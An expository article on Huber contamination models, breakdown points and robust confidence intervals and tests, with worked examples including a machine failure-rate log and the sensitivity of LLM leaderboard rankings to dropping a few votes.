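# Huber contamination and breakdown points in statistical performance guarantees

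## Contaminated data and the breakdown point

Robust statistics is the study of how statistical methods behave when the data do not quite fit the assumptions behind them. Proofs of error bounds, confidence intervals and prediction sets usually assume that every record is an independent draw from the distribution of interest, though textbooks often leave this assumption unstated. Two ideas from robust statistics help describe what happens when it fails for a small share of the records. Huber contamination, named after the Swiss statistician Peter Huber, is a model of data in which a limited fraction comes from a different source. The breakdown point is the smallest such fraction that can make a statistical result worthless.

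Contaminated data can make a statistical guarantee false, or leave it true but too loose to be useful. Suppose a laboratory takes 1,000 independent measurements with a known standard deviation σ of 1. The sample mean then lies within 0.062 of the true mean about 95% of the time. If someone mistypes a single value of 1.5 as 1,500, the sample mean rises by about 1.5, roughly 24 times the stated margin, and the interval misses the true mean. If the laboratory instead estimates σ from the same data, the typo inflates that estimate to about 47 and the margin to about 2.9. The interval then probably still covers the true mean, but it is too wide to be of much use.

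Bad records are common. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reported that a spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8–12% gross errors, and that a study of seismogram readings found 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected ones. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values were typical, and already worried that computers were processing more and more data that no competent statistician had looked at. These counts are half a century old and are a poor guide to error rates in, for instance, text scraped from the web.

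Much smaller fractions of contamination can matter too. On exactly normal data, the standard deviation measures spread more efficiently than the mean absolute deviation. Hampel recounts an example in which the American statistician John Tukey mixed in a few values from a normal distribution three times as wide. At 0.18% contamination, the mean absolute deviation becomes more efficient.

### Models of contamination

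Huber's model first appeared in 1964 in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, reprinted 1992), which looked for good estimates of the center of a normal distribution when some of the data are not normal. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, called it the founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures".

Let P be the clean distribution, the one about which the guarantee is meant to speak. The data come instead from

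P′ = (1−ε)P + εQ,

where ε is the contamination fraction and Q is any distribution at all. The set of all such P′ is the Huber contamination neighborhood of P. To draw one record from P′, toss a coin that lands heads with probability ε. On heads, draw from Q, and on tails, draw from P. The analyst sees the record but not the coin. Whoever chooses Q may know P and the analyst's method, but does not see the sample and cannot touch the clean records. This is additive contamination. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give an equivalent condition for discrete data: p′(x) ≥ (1−ε)p(x) at every point x. No value can lose more than a share ε of its clean probability.

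Replacement contamination is harsher than Huber's model. An adversary reads a whole clean sample of n records, then replaces up to a fraction ε of them. The adversary can thus delete the records that matter most, which Huber's model forbids, and can tailor the fakes to the particular sample. This is called "strong contamination" in the estimation literature and "nasty noise" in learning theory (Blanc and Valiant, 2024, *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*).

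Between the two lies the total variation ball. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any one event, and the ball contains every P′ within distance ε of P. An equivalent picture is an adversary who draws a record from P and may swap it for another, as long as swaps happen with probability at most ε overall. The decision to swap may depend on that record's value, so this adversary can also delete. But the adversary must fix the rule before seeing the sample. (Divergence balls, such as the set of distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of P, are another matter: they can exclude even a tiny ε if Q puts mass where P has none.)

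The Huber neighborhood is contained in the total variation ball of the same ε, because P′(A) − P(A) = ε(Q(A) − P(A)) for every event A, and the right-hand side is at most ε in absolute value. The reverse inclusion fails. If ε is 5% and an event has clean probability 5%, a distribution in the total variation ball can give that event probability zero, but every distribution in the Huber neighborhood gives it at least 4.75%.

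An adversary confined to the total variation ball changes about εn records, with some random variation, so a replacement adversary allowed to change slightly more than εn records can imitate it. This is not strict containment, because replacement contamination acts on a sample rather than on a distribution.

For the problem of deciding between two known distributions, Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, a test against total variation contamination at level ε needs at least as many samples as one against Huber contamination at ε, and no more than one against Huber contamination at 2ε. They also showed that the factor of 2 cannot be improved in general. Blanc and Valiant proved a general result that an algorithm that works against an adversary who commits in advance will also work against one who sees the data, if the analyst collects a larger sample and runs the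 algorithm on a random part of it. Their bound on the larger sample grows as the fourth power of the original size, and also depends on how many different corruptions of a record the adversary may choose from. Blanc, Lange, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, had earlier proved such an equivalence for additive contamination, whose adaptive form the security literature calls data poisoning.

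Some of that extra data is unavoidable. Canonne, Hopkins, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* that testing the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian takes n samples against the additive adversary who commits before seeing the data, and roughly n^(4/3) against the adversary who sees the data first.

These equivalences are useful to people who can collect more data or accept a different ε. A factor of 2 matters to someone with a fixed dataset who wants to know whether a guarantee survives 10% or 20% contamination, so they have to say which contamination model applies.

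The effect of bad records also depends on when they arrive. In training data, they can change the fitted model. In calibration or test data, they leave the model intact but may make its threshold or measured failure rate wrong. At deployment, the model and the measurements may both be sound, but some of the inputs no longer come from P.

### One inequality for every event

Huber's model gives a simple bound that covers many of these situations. Let A be any event, such as "the model errs on this input" or "the measurement exceeds 10". By definition P′(A) = (1−ε)P(A) + εQ(A). Nobody knows Q(A), but it is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

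(1−ε)P(A) ≤ P′(A) ≤ (1−ε)P(A) + ε.

If A and its complement are both possible outcomes, the adversary can reach the lower end by putting all of Q outside A and the upper end by putting all of Q inside A.

Read from left to right, the inequality converts a guarantee for clean data into one for contaminated data. When ε is 10%, an event with clean probability 2% has probability between 1.8% and 11.8%. The probability can rise by 9.8 percentage points but fall by only 0.2, because the adversary can add far more bad cases than the clean data contained.

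Read the other way, it recovers a clean probability from a contaminated one:

(P′(A) − ε)/(1−ε) ≤ P(A) ≤ P′(A)/(1−ε).

The upper bound on the clean probability is surprisingly close to the contaminated probability. If an event has probability 1% in the contaminated distribution and ε is 10%, then its clean probability is at most 1.11%, because additive contamination can only dilute bad events, not remove them. Under the total variation ball, the adversary can also delete probability mass, so the corresponding bound is P(A) ≤ P′(A) + ε, or 11% with the same numbers. These bounds apply to true probabilities, and estimates from a finite sample also have ordinary random error.

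### Two definitions of breakdown

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel 1971). Roughly, it is the largest distance ε for which some fixed bounded region, smaller than the whole range of possible answers, eventually contains the estimates as the sample grows, for every distribution closer than ε to P. Hampel measured distance with the Prokhorov metric, in which two distributions are within ε of each other if their draws can be paired so that, except with probability ε, the paired values differ by at most ε. The metric therefore allows for a few gross errors as well as slight rounding of every value.

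For most purposes a simpler version with Huber's neighborhood will do. Write T(P) for the value that an estimator approaches with unlimited data from P. Its maximum bias at contamination ε is

b(ε) = sup over Q of |T((1−ε)P + εQ) − T(P)|,

the largest shift that any choice of Q can cause. The breakdown point is the smallest ε at which b(ε) is infinite.

In 1983 David Donoho and Huber gave a definition that needs no distributions at all, only a sample. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, write it as

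(1/n) · min{k : replacing k of the n records can move the estimate beyond all bounds}.

The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, which tends to zero as the sample grows, because a single corrupted record can move it arbitrarily far. For example, the values 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.9 have a mean of 2.46. If 2.9 becomes 2,900, the mean rises to about 582, and a larger error would raise it further. In Huber's model, any ε above zero allows the mean to be shifted without limit, because the adversary can place Q as far away as they like.

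The median of the same five values is 2.4, and turning 2.9 into 2,900 leaves it there. With any two values replaced, the median still lies somewhere between 2.1 and 2.9. Three replacements put it wherever the adversary wants. In general it takes ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ replacements out of n, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the breakdown point tends to one half. (Some authors count the largest number of bad records an estimator survives instead of the smallest number that breaks it. In the *Short course on robust statistics* (2025), for example, the mean scores exactly 0.)

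The two definitions can lead to different conclusions in small samples. In Huber's model, each record is independently bad with probability ε, so the number of bad records is εn only on average. With ten records and ε = 40%, the chance of five or more bad ones, enough to break the median, is about 37%. With a hundred records, the chance of fifty or more is about 3%.

### How far the median moves before it breaks

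An estimator that has not broken down can still be wrong. For clean data from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the median's maximum bias has an exact formula. The adversary does best by putting all of Q far out on one side, say the right. The contaminated median is then the point b, measured from the true center, below which half of the total mass lies, and only clean mass lies there. So (1−ε)Φ(b/σ) = 1/2, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and

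b(ε) = σ·Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))).

As ε approaches one half, the argument of Φ⁻¹ approaches 1, so the bias goes to infinity. The table compares the formula with its linear approximation at ε = 0, which has a slope of about 1.25σ.

| Contamination ε | Maximum bias of the median | Straight-line approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07σ | 0.06σ |
| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.13σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ | 0.25σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ | 0.38σ |
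| 40% | 0.97σ | 0.50σ |
| 49% | 2.06σ | 0.61σ |

Hampel had this approximation in mind when he invented the breakdown point. In a comment printed with Davies and Gather (2005), *Breakdown and Groups*, he explains that the slope describes the effect of a tiny contamination, and that people needed some indication of how far they could trust it. The simplest indication was the distance to the nearest point where the function becomes infinite. Hampel's rule of thumb is that the straight line is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, these thresholds are 12.5% and 25%, which fit the table fairly well.

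No other estimator that moves with the data when they are all shifted does better on this measure. The *Short course* proves this by constructing a contaminated distribution that is consistent with two true centers 2b(ε) apart. Any such estimator must be off by at least b(ε) in one of the two cases.

More data does not reduce the bias, but it does shrink a confidence interval computed as if the data were clean, so the interval narrows around the wrong value. At ε = 10%, the worst-case bias exceeds the median's usual standard error once there are more than about 80 records. Beyond that point, each additional record makes the interval less likely to contain the true value in the worst case.

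### Why one half is the ceiling

Intuitively, the ceiling exists because, once half of the data are bad, the data cannot show which half is good. Hannu Oja gives a short argument in another comment on Davies and Gather's 2005 paper. It assumes an even number of records and a translation equivariant estimator, which means that adding a constant to every record adds the same constant to the estimate. Adding c to the first half of the records gives one corrupted sample, and subtracting c from the original second half gives another. Each differs from the original sample in half of its records. The first corrupted sample is the second shifted by c, so their estimates must differ by exactly c. As c grows without limit, the two estimates cannot both stay near the original estimate.

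Equivariance is crucial to the argument, as Davies and Gather show. Their general upper bound on the breakdown point is (1−Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest share of the data that can stay fixed under a relevant transformation that moves the estimate without limit when repeated. A shift moves every point, so Δ is zero for location estimates and the bound is one half.

Repeated values in a sample lower the breakdown point of estimates of spread. In a sample of eleven numbers where 1.3 occurs five times, for example, the breakdown point can be at most 3/11. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median, has a breakdown point of only 1/11 on this sample. Changing the single value 1.0 to 1.3 makes six of the eleven values identical, so the estimated spread falls to zero, which counts as breakdown for a measure of spread. An estimator's breakdown point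 can therefore depend on the sample.

Without equivariance, the upper bound on the breakdown point no longer holds. An estimator that always returns 7 never breaks down, though it is useless. Any estimator can also be clipped to the interval from −n to n, where n is the sample size. The clipped estimator cannot break down in the formal sense, because n is finite, yet with 1,000 records a single typo can still move a clipped mean to 1,000. Davies and Gather write that they know of no case where anyone has proved an upper bound below 1 for a class of reasonable estimators without some appeal to equivariance. In the same discussion, Xuming He recommends keeping to the spirit of the definition and being suspicious of any claimed breakdown point of 1, which seems right.

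A high breakdown point is not always worth the loss of efficiency. On clean Gaussian data, the median needs about 57% more records than the mean for the same precision. A mean that discards the highest and lowest 6% of the records breaks down at only 6% contamination, but in Hampel's 1973 survey it stays more than about 95% efficient across Tukey's mildly contaminated mixtures, up to ε = 10%. For a single average, the loss need not be large, because Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that some compromises between the mean and the median also have a breakdown point of one half. It is harder to combine a high breakdown point with high efficiency in regression.

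Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, complained that people had exaggerated the importance of high-breakdown regression methods, and named his 1983 paper with Donoho as one of the causes. He wrote that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% is "just as foolish" as uncritically using a procedure that breaks down below 5%.

### From estimators to guarantees

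Divergence to infinity is a convenient sign that a location estimate has failed, but it does not suit every estimator. In the 2005 discussion, Marc Genton and André Lucas point out that in a simple time-series model, one huge outlier drives the least-squares estimate to zero, the middle of the allowed range. The estimate is finite but contains no information about the clean data. They propose defining breakdown as this loss of information. Xuming He similarly suggests that a classification rule has broken down when it does no better than a random guess.

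Similarly, the breakdown point of a guarantee is the smallest contamination fraction at which the stated bound becomes vacuous, meaning true whatever happens. Examples of vacuous bounds are a bound of 100% on an error rate and a confidence interval that covers the whole real line.

This number can differ from the breakdown point of the estimator behind the guarantee. Suppose an analyst knows ε, has unlimited contaminated data, and wants to bound the clean median m of a continuous distribution. The event "a record is at most m" has clean probability one half, so by the mixture inequality its contaminated probability lies between (1−ε)/2 and (1+ε)/2. Whatever P and Q are, m therefore lies between the (1−ε)/2 and (1+ε)/2 quantiles of the contaminated distribution, which are the 45th and 55th percentiles when ε is 10%.

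If the adversary puts all of Q far to the left, the lower quantile falls among the fake points once ε reaches (1−ε)/2, that is, at ε = 1/3. The adversary can then drag that quantile down without limit, which makes the lower bound on m vacuous. At ε = 1/3 the sample median is still no further out than the lower quartile of the clean data. Between one third and one half, the estimate remains tolerable, but the analyst can no longer prove that it is.

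Stronger assumptions about the clean distribution P can let a guarantee tolerate more contamination. If the analyst knows that the clean data are Gaussian with a known σ, then the true center lies within b(ε) of the contaminated median, and b(ε) is finite for every ε below one half. The guarantee's breakdown point therefore depends on the estimator, the contamination model and the assumptions about P.

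A guarantee can also lose its value long before it becomes vacuous. If a probability is at most 2% under clean data, it is at most (1−ε)·2% + ε under contamination. This bound is below 100% for every ε short of 1, so in the strict sense the guarantee hardly breaks down at all. But for someone who needs the probability to stay under 5%, it fails at ε of about 3%. A threshold breakdown point, the smallest contamination that moves a statistic by a prescribed finite amount, describes that need better.

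Finally, most robust guarantees assume some value of ε, and they can fail badly if that value is slightly wrong. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed a pair of distributions on three points for which the standard robust test, tuned to one contamination level, fails at a slightly higher one. As the sample grows, the sum of its two worst-case error probabilities tends to 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

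## A failure rate measured on partly corrupted tests

Suppose an engineer runs 3,000 independent tests of a machine and records no failures. The machine may still fail occasionally, since one that fails once in 10,000 tests would get through all 3,000 about three times in four. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate p at which 3,000 passes in a row would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1−p)^3000 = 0.05 gives p = 0.0998%, or about 0.1%. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests.)

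Now let the log contain 1% additive contamination. Each record has a 1% chance of coming from somewhere else, for instance from a simulator that somebody left connected and that passes every test. The 3,000 passes still limit the failure rate of the mixture to 0.0998%. By the mixture inequality, the clean rate is at most 1/(1−ε) times as high:

0.0998% / 0.99 = 0.101%.

In effect, the engineer has about 2,970 genuine tests instead of 3,000, all of them passes, and 3/2,970 is again 0.101%.

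The limit is much higher if somebody can read the finished log and rewrite up to 30 records, which is also 1%. The original log may then have contained as many as 30 failures, so the engineer has to compute the limit as if it did. The number of rare failures roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and a Poisson count of 30 or fewer has a 5% chance when the expected count is 40.7. The limit is therefore

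40.7 / 3,000 = 1.36%.

A better analysis cannot lower the 1.36% bound, because a machine with a failure rate just under 1.36% produces 30 or fewer failures more than 5% of the time, and the adversary can then hide all of them.

| Share of bad records | Limit under additive contamination | Limit under replacement contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| 0.1% | 0.100% | 0.26% |
| 1% | 0.101% | 1.36% |
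| 5% | 0.105% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 0.111% | 11% |

The difference lies in whether the adversary can remove failures. Vallinayagam and colleagues also study subtractive contamination, in which an adversary can only remove records, as when a tester discards failed runs. No value's probability may rise by more than a fraction ε of its clean probability, so p′(x) ≤ (1+ε)p(x). Applied to the passes, this gives a limit of (0.0998% + 1%)/1.01 = 1.09%. The total variation ball, which allows both additions and removals, gives 1.10%, so removal accounts for nearly all of the damage. The increase from 1.10% to 1.36% comes from letting the adversary see the log first. It can then use all 30 changes on failures, whereas a rule fixed in advance will sometimes leave a few failures in place.

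The engineer can show a failure rate below 1% with 300 genuine passes, so that guarantee holds under additive contamination of up to 90%. It fails once an adversary can rewrite 21 records, or 0.7% of the log.

Additive contamination distorts the result in the other direction, by adding false failures. If the log shows 30 failures in 3,000 tests, 1% contamination could account for all of them. The upper limit on the failure rate barely changes, but the lower limit falls to zero. An engineer could then not use the log to prove that a competitor's machine is unreliable.

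### A two-sided interval for a proportion

Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, work out how short a two-sided interval can be in Huber's model. They start from a simple identity, in which Bernoulli(p) stands for a test that fails with probability p:

Bernoulli(0.1) = 0.9 · Bernoulli(0) + 0.1 · Bernoulli(1).

If 10% of tests are recorded as failures, the machine may fail 10% of the time and the log may be accurate, or the machine may never fail and 10% of the log may be contaminated. Both cases produce the same data, so an analyst who cannot rule out either one needs an interval that contains both 0% and 10%, however many tests there are.

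A log without failures is an exception, because the engineer then needs only a rough upper bound on ε. Additive contamination cannot remove failures from the log, so a long run of passes is likely only if the failure rate is near zero. Cho and colleagues show that as long as ε is below one half, the interval from 0 to 4·log(2/α)/n has coverage of at least 1−α when every test passes. For 3,000 tests and 95% coverage, its upper end is 0.49%. This bound is loose, since dividing the one-sided limit of 0.0998% by one half gives 0.2%.

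For intermediate cases, an analyst can use the same one-sided reasoning twice. If the contamination is at most ε_max, the observed share of failures is on average at least (1−ε_max)p, which gives an upper limit on p. Applying the argument to passes gives a lower limit. With plenty of data and a cap of 10%, an observed failure share of 50% yields an interval from 44.4% to 55.6%, and a share of 2% yields one from 0 to 2.2%. The interval is narrower when the observed share is close to 0 or 100%.

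Cho and colleagues' general result covers n batches of k tests each, where contamination may replace the count for a whole batch. Up to constant factors, the shortest possible interval when the analyst knows ε has length

√(p(1−p)/k) · (1/√n + ε) + (1/k)(1/n + ε).

If the analyst knows only a constant cap on ε, the best length is

min{ √(p(1−p)/k) · (1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))) + 1/k, p, 1−p } + (1/k)(1/n + ε).

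For single tests (k = 1), this reduces to min(p, 1−p) + 1/n + ε. As n grows, it stays roughly constant at p = 0.1, but at p = 0 it shrinks like 1/n if the data are clean. For large batches, the binomial distribution is approximately Gaussian and the logarithmic terms dominate.

Cho and colleagues also consider a random network in which an ε share of the nodes may have arbitrary links. The best estimate of the link probability is about as accurate as in the corresponding binomial problem. But if the analyst does not know ε, no valid interval can get shorter as ε falls, because such an interval could be used to detect hidden communities in networks where detection is known to be impossible.

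### The mean of Gaussian data

The logarithms come from earlier work on the Gaussian mean. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, consider data with a standard deviation of 1 and Huber contamination. If the analyst knows ε, an interval around the median achieves the best possible order of length, 1/√n + ε. If the analyst knows only that ε is at most 5%, the best order is

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

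Even with no contamination, the length shrinks only at the rate 1/√(log n), so halving it requires increasing the sample size from n to n⁴.

Luo and Gao construct an interval that achieves this order without using ε. It combines limits from many quantiles of the sample, since quantiles far in the tails are informative when contamination is low. The table gives the interval's approximate length on clean data, calculated from their formula for 95% coverage. The table also includes a cruder alternative, the median with a margin wide enough for its maximum bias at 5% contamination.

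| Interval for the mean (σ = 1) | 3,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook interval, assuming ε = 0 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| Median, widened for ε = 5% | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Luo and Gao's interval for unknown ε | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The crude interval from the widened median never shrinks below about 0.13. Luo and Gao's eventually does, but only at sample sizes far beyond any real dataset, so an analyst who trusts the 5% cap should use the widened median. At a million records, that interval is still about 35 times as wide as it would be if ε were known.

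### Why point estimates escape the cost

A point estimate is almost as accurate when ε is unknown as when it is known. The median's formula does not contain ε, and its error is of order 1/√n + ε for any ε. If the data are clean, the median is accurate even if the analyst does not know they are clean. An interval also needs a width, and the right width depends on ε.

The data often cannot settle this, because contaminated data from one parameter can look like clean data from another. Suppose the true mean is r and the adversary controls 5% of the data. To make the mixture look exactly like clean data with mean 0, the bad records must have the density

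q(x) = 20φ(x) − 19φ(x−r),

where φ is the standard normal density. A density cannot be negative, so the ratio φ(x−r)/φ(x) must never exceed 20/19. For Gaussian data the ratio is exp(rx − r²/2), which grows without limit to the right, so a perfect imitation is impossible for any r above zero. But n Gaussian records rarely contain a value much beyond √(2·log n). The adversary can ignore the tail past that point, and the imitation then works for r up to a constant divided by √(log n). This is where the slow rate comes from.

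The Laplace distribution, with density ½·exp(−|x−θ|), has heavier tails than the Gaussian. The ratio of the shifted density to the unshifted one never exceeds e^r, so the adversary can achieve a perfect imitation whenever the shift r is at most log(20/19), about 0.051. Luo and Gao conclude that no valid interval can keep shrinking as the sample grows, even if every record is clean. If the analyst knows ε, the Laplace and Gaussian problems are equally hard.

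How much an unknown ε enlarges a confidence set depends on what the contamination can imitate. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, study linear regression in which an unknown share of the noise terms is arbitrary. Their intervals for single coefficients have length of order 1/(√n·(1−ε)), the same as when ε is known. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that not knowing ε again leads to larger confidence sets in the high-dimensional version of the Gaussian problem.

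### A robust test tuned to the wrong ε

Hypothesis tests raise the same difficulty. The standard robust design for deciding between two distributions p and q is a likelihood ratio test with a cap on how strongly any single record can count for either side, and the right cap depends on ε. The three-point example of Vallinayagam and colleagues, in which a slightly wrong ε ruins this test, uses a small number a and the distributions

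p = (½ − 10a, ½ + 8a, 2a) and q = (½, ½, 0).

On clean data, the third value is conclusive evidence for p, because q never produces it. An adversary with ε = 2a/(1+2a) can add enough third values to q's data to match their frequency under p, so they are no longer evidence for either distribution. A test built for a slightly smaller ε still counts each one in favor of p. These small errors add up and outweigh the real evidence from the other two values. With a large enough sample, the test almost always chooses p when q is true.

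With a = 0.01%, for example, a test built for 0.016% contamination fails in this way at 0.020%. A test built for 0.020% would work, given enough data.

Building in a safety margin can greatly increase the sample size needed. For the same pair of distributions, a negligible relative increase in ε can raise the required sample from nearly 1/a to about 1/a². Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that changes in ε of order ε² cannot have this effect, but few people know their contamination fraction that precisely. The researchers chose this pair to show the problem, so the example does not establish that robust tests are usually this sensitive.

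### Milder adversaries

Huber's adversary may be unrealistically powerful. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, argue that in many experiments the contamination enters before the measurement. A few cells of the wrong type may slip into a sequencing run, for example, but the laboratory measures every cell in the same way. A bad record then has an arbitrary mean plus the same Gaussian noise as everything else:

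(1−ε)·N(θ, σ²) + ε·∫N(η, σ²)dQ(η).

This is called noise-oblivious or mean-shift contamination. The adversary chooses the distribution Q of the shifted means η but cannot shape the noise. This rules out the imitation described above, because its bad records do not look like a mixture of Gaussians with the required variance. Wang and colleagues use this restriction to test candidate values of θ. For each candidate, they subtract its contribution from the data (in Fourier form) and discard the candidate if no mixture of Gaussians could have produced the remainder.

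With a known σ but an unknown ε, the best possible length is of order

σ·( n^(−1/4) + √ε / √max(1, log(e·n·ε²)) ).

For clean data and a million records, n^(−1/4) is about 0.03, ignoring constant factors, compared with 0.27 for 1/√(log n) in Huber's model and 0.001 for 1/√n when the analyst knows ε. The milder assumption helps a great deal, but the length still shrinks more slowly than it would if ε were known. If σ is also unknown, the length cannot shrink faster than σ·n^(−1/8).

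Milder contamination also helps point estimates. Under mean-shift contamination, unlike in Huber's model, more data can bring the error down to zero for both Gaussian and Laplace noise, as *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) notes from earlier work. According to *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026), the number of records needed grows only polynomially with the desired accuracy for Laplace noise, but exponentially for Gaussian noise. This is the reverse of Luo and Gao's problem, where Laplace data were the hopeless case.

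These gains depend on the bad records being as noisy as the good ones. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) points out that if outliers can have a smaller variance, an adversary can use them to reproduce Huber contamination, and the error no longer goes to zero. An analyst also cannot let the data decide which model to use. Wang and colleagues prove that an interval valid for every Huber contamination cannot be as short as possible when the contamination is mild.

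The milder model is reasonable for an experimenter who controls the instrument, but not for a deliberate adversary, who can edit the records after the measurement and has no reason to imitate its noise. Wang and colleagues accept that analysts who see only the final data must use Huber's model. Even Huber's model is too mild if the adversary can delete records, as in the engineer's log, where deletion raised the limit more than tenfold.

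### The contamination needed to change a result

Another way to avoid excessive pessimism is to ask how many records of the actual dataset would have to change before the conclusion did. This approach needs no assumed value of ε. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define two quantities for an estimate θ̂ computed from n records. The threshold breakdown point for a shift η is

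(1/n) · min{m : replacing at most m records can move θ̂ by at least η}.

Conversely, the m-sensitivity is the largest shift that replacing m records can cause. As η goes to infinity, the threshold breakdown point becomes the ordinary finite-sample breakdown point.

The calculation is simple for the observed failure rate because moving it by one percentage point requires changing 1% of the records. Ke and Avella Medina give an exact formula for location M-estimators, which include the mean, the median and Huber's compromises between them. Such an estimate solves Σψ(xᵢ − θ̂) = 0, where ψ is a nondecreasing function that determines how strongly each record influences the estimate. The mean uses ψ(u) = u, and the median uses the sign of u.

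To push the estimate up as far as possible, an adversary takes the m smallest records and sends them to plus infinity, where each pulls with force ψ(∞). With the records sorted from smallest to largest as x₍₁₎, …, x₍ₙ₎, an upward shift of η is possible if

Σ_{i>m} ψ(x₍ᵢ₎ − θ̂ − η) + m·ψ(∞) ≥ 0.

For a downward shift, the adversary sends the m largest records to minus infinity, and the condition is

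Σ_{i≤n−m} ψ(x₍ᵢ₎ − θ̂ + η) + m·ψ(−∞) ≤ 0.

The threshold breakdown point is the smallest m that satisfies either condition, divided by n.

In the earlier sample of 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.9, one replacement can raise the median from 2.4 to 2.6 or lower it to 2.3, so the m-sensitivity for m = 1 is 0.2. Two replacements can raise it to 2.9, a shift of 0.5. The threshold breakdown point is therefore 1/5 for a shift of 0.1 and 2/5 for a shift of 0.3. For any shift above 0.5 it equals the ordinary breakdown point, 3/5.

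These numbers depend on the spread of the data, whereas the ordinary breakdown point of these estimators does not. In simulations with 1,000 records, Ke and Avella Medina found that heavier-tailed samples tended to allow larger shifts for the same number of changes. They also provide a bootstrap method that randomly reweights the records to compute confidence intervals for the results, which vary from sample to sample.

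A hypothesis test breaks down when contamination reverses its decision. Ke and Avella Medina follow Zhang's 1996 definition of a test's breakdown point as the smallest share of records that must be replaced to turn a rejection into a non-rejection or the reverse. An adversary can reverse the decision by moving the estimate or by changing its standard error, so bounds on both give bounds on the test's breakdown point. In simulations with Gaussian data, rejections were easiest to overturn when the true effect was close to zero.

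The method was applied to a trial of calcium and blood pressure with 21 African-American men, 10 of whom took calcium and 11 a placebo. The difference between the groups was not significant. With an estimator based on Huber's loss, changing one man's record is enough to make the result significant at the one-sided 5% level, but not at the 0.1% level. The example shows that a robust estimator does not guarantee a robust decision, although a small trial with a result near the 5% threshold will always be fragile, whatever the estimator.

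### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

Results from large samples can be just as fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one language model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Removing 2 of the 57,477 votes in a historical dataset changed the top-ranked model.

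Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long. Huang and colleagues instead estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models, drop the most influential votes, and recompute the scores exactly. Every reversal they report is therefore real, but dropping fewer votes might sometimes produce the same reversal. They applied the method to several other leaderboards and, for comparison, to two sports.

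| Dataset | Judge | Dropped to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
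| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two decisive Chatbot Arena votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview. The top two were almost tied, so a tiny shift in their scores was enough to reverse them. The basketball figure suggests that close competition matters more than anything peculiar to language models. A reader who sees only the ranking can't tell how narrow the lead is. Huang and colleagues also found cases where a model was the sole leader after the site used bootstrap intervals to allow for sampling error, but lost that position once they dropped a small share of the votes.

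MT-bench was the only language-model leaderboard that withstood the removal of 1% of its votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges may be the reason. It also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them.

These figures describe a worst case, and a result can depend on two odd votes even if everyone voted in good faith. Deliberate manipulation is also possible. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred votes, injected into a platform with about 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings, and other work in which attackers could tell which model had written an answer and vote accordingly. These attackers only add votes. Added records could barely move the upper limit in the engineer's log, because extra passes cannot cancel a failure, but extra wins on a leaderboard do cancel losses, so an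 attacker does not need to delete any votes.

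## An average estimated in many dimensions

Many averages are long vectors rather than single numbers like a failure rate. The mean of a set of text embeddings (lists of numbers that encode passages of text) can have thousands of entries, and so can the gradients that a training algorithm averages at each step. Suppose the clean records are Gaussian vectors with d = 10,000 independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 1. An analyst estimates their mean and measures the error by Euclidean distance. On clean data, the sample mean of n records has an error of about √(d/n), which is 0.1 for a million records and 0.01 for a hundred million.

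An obvious robust method is to take the median of each coordinate separately. At 1% contamination, the maximum bias of one median is 0.0127. An adversary can cause that bias in every coordinate at once by placing all the bad records far out in the direction in which every coordinate increases. By Pythagoras, the total error is then

√10,000 × 0.0127 = 1.27.

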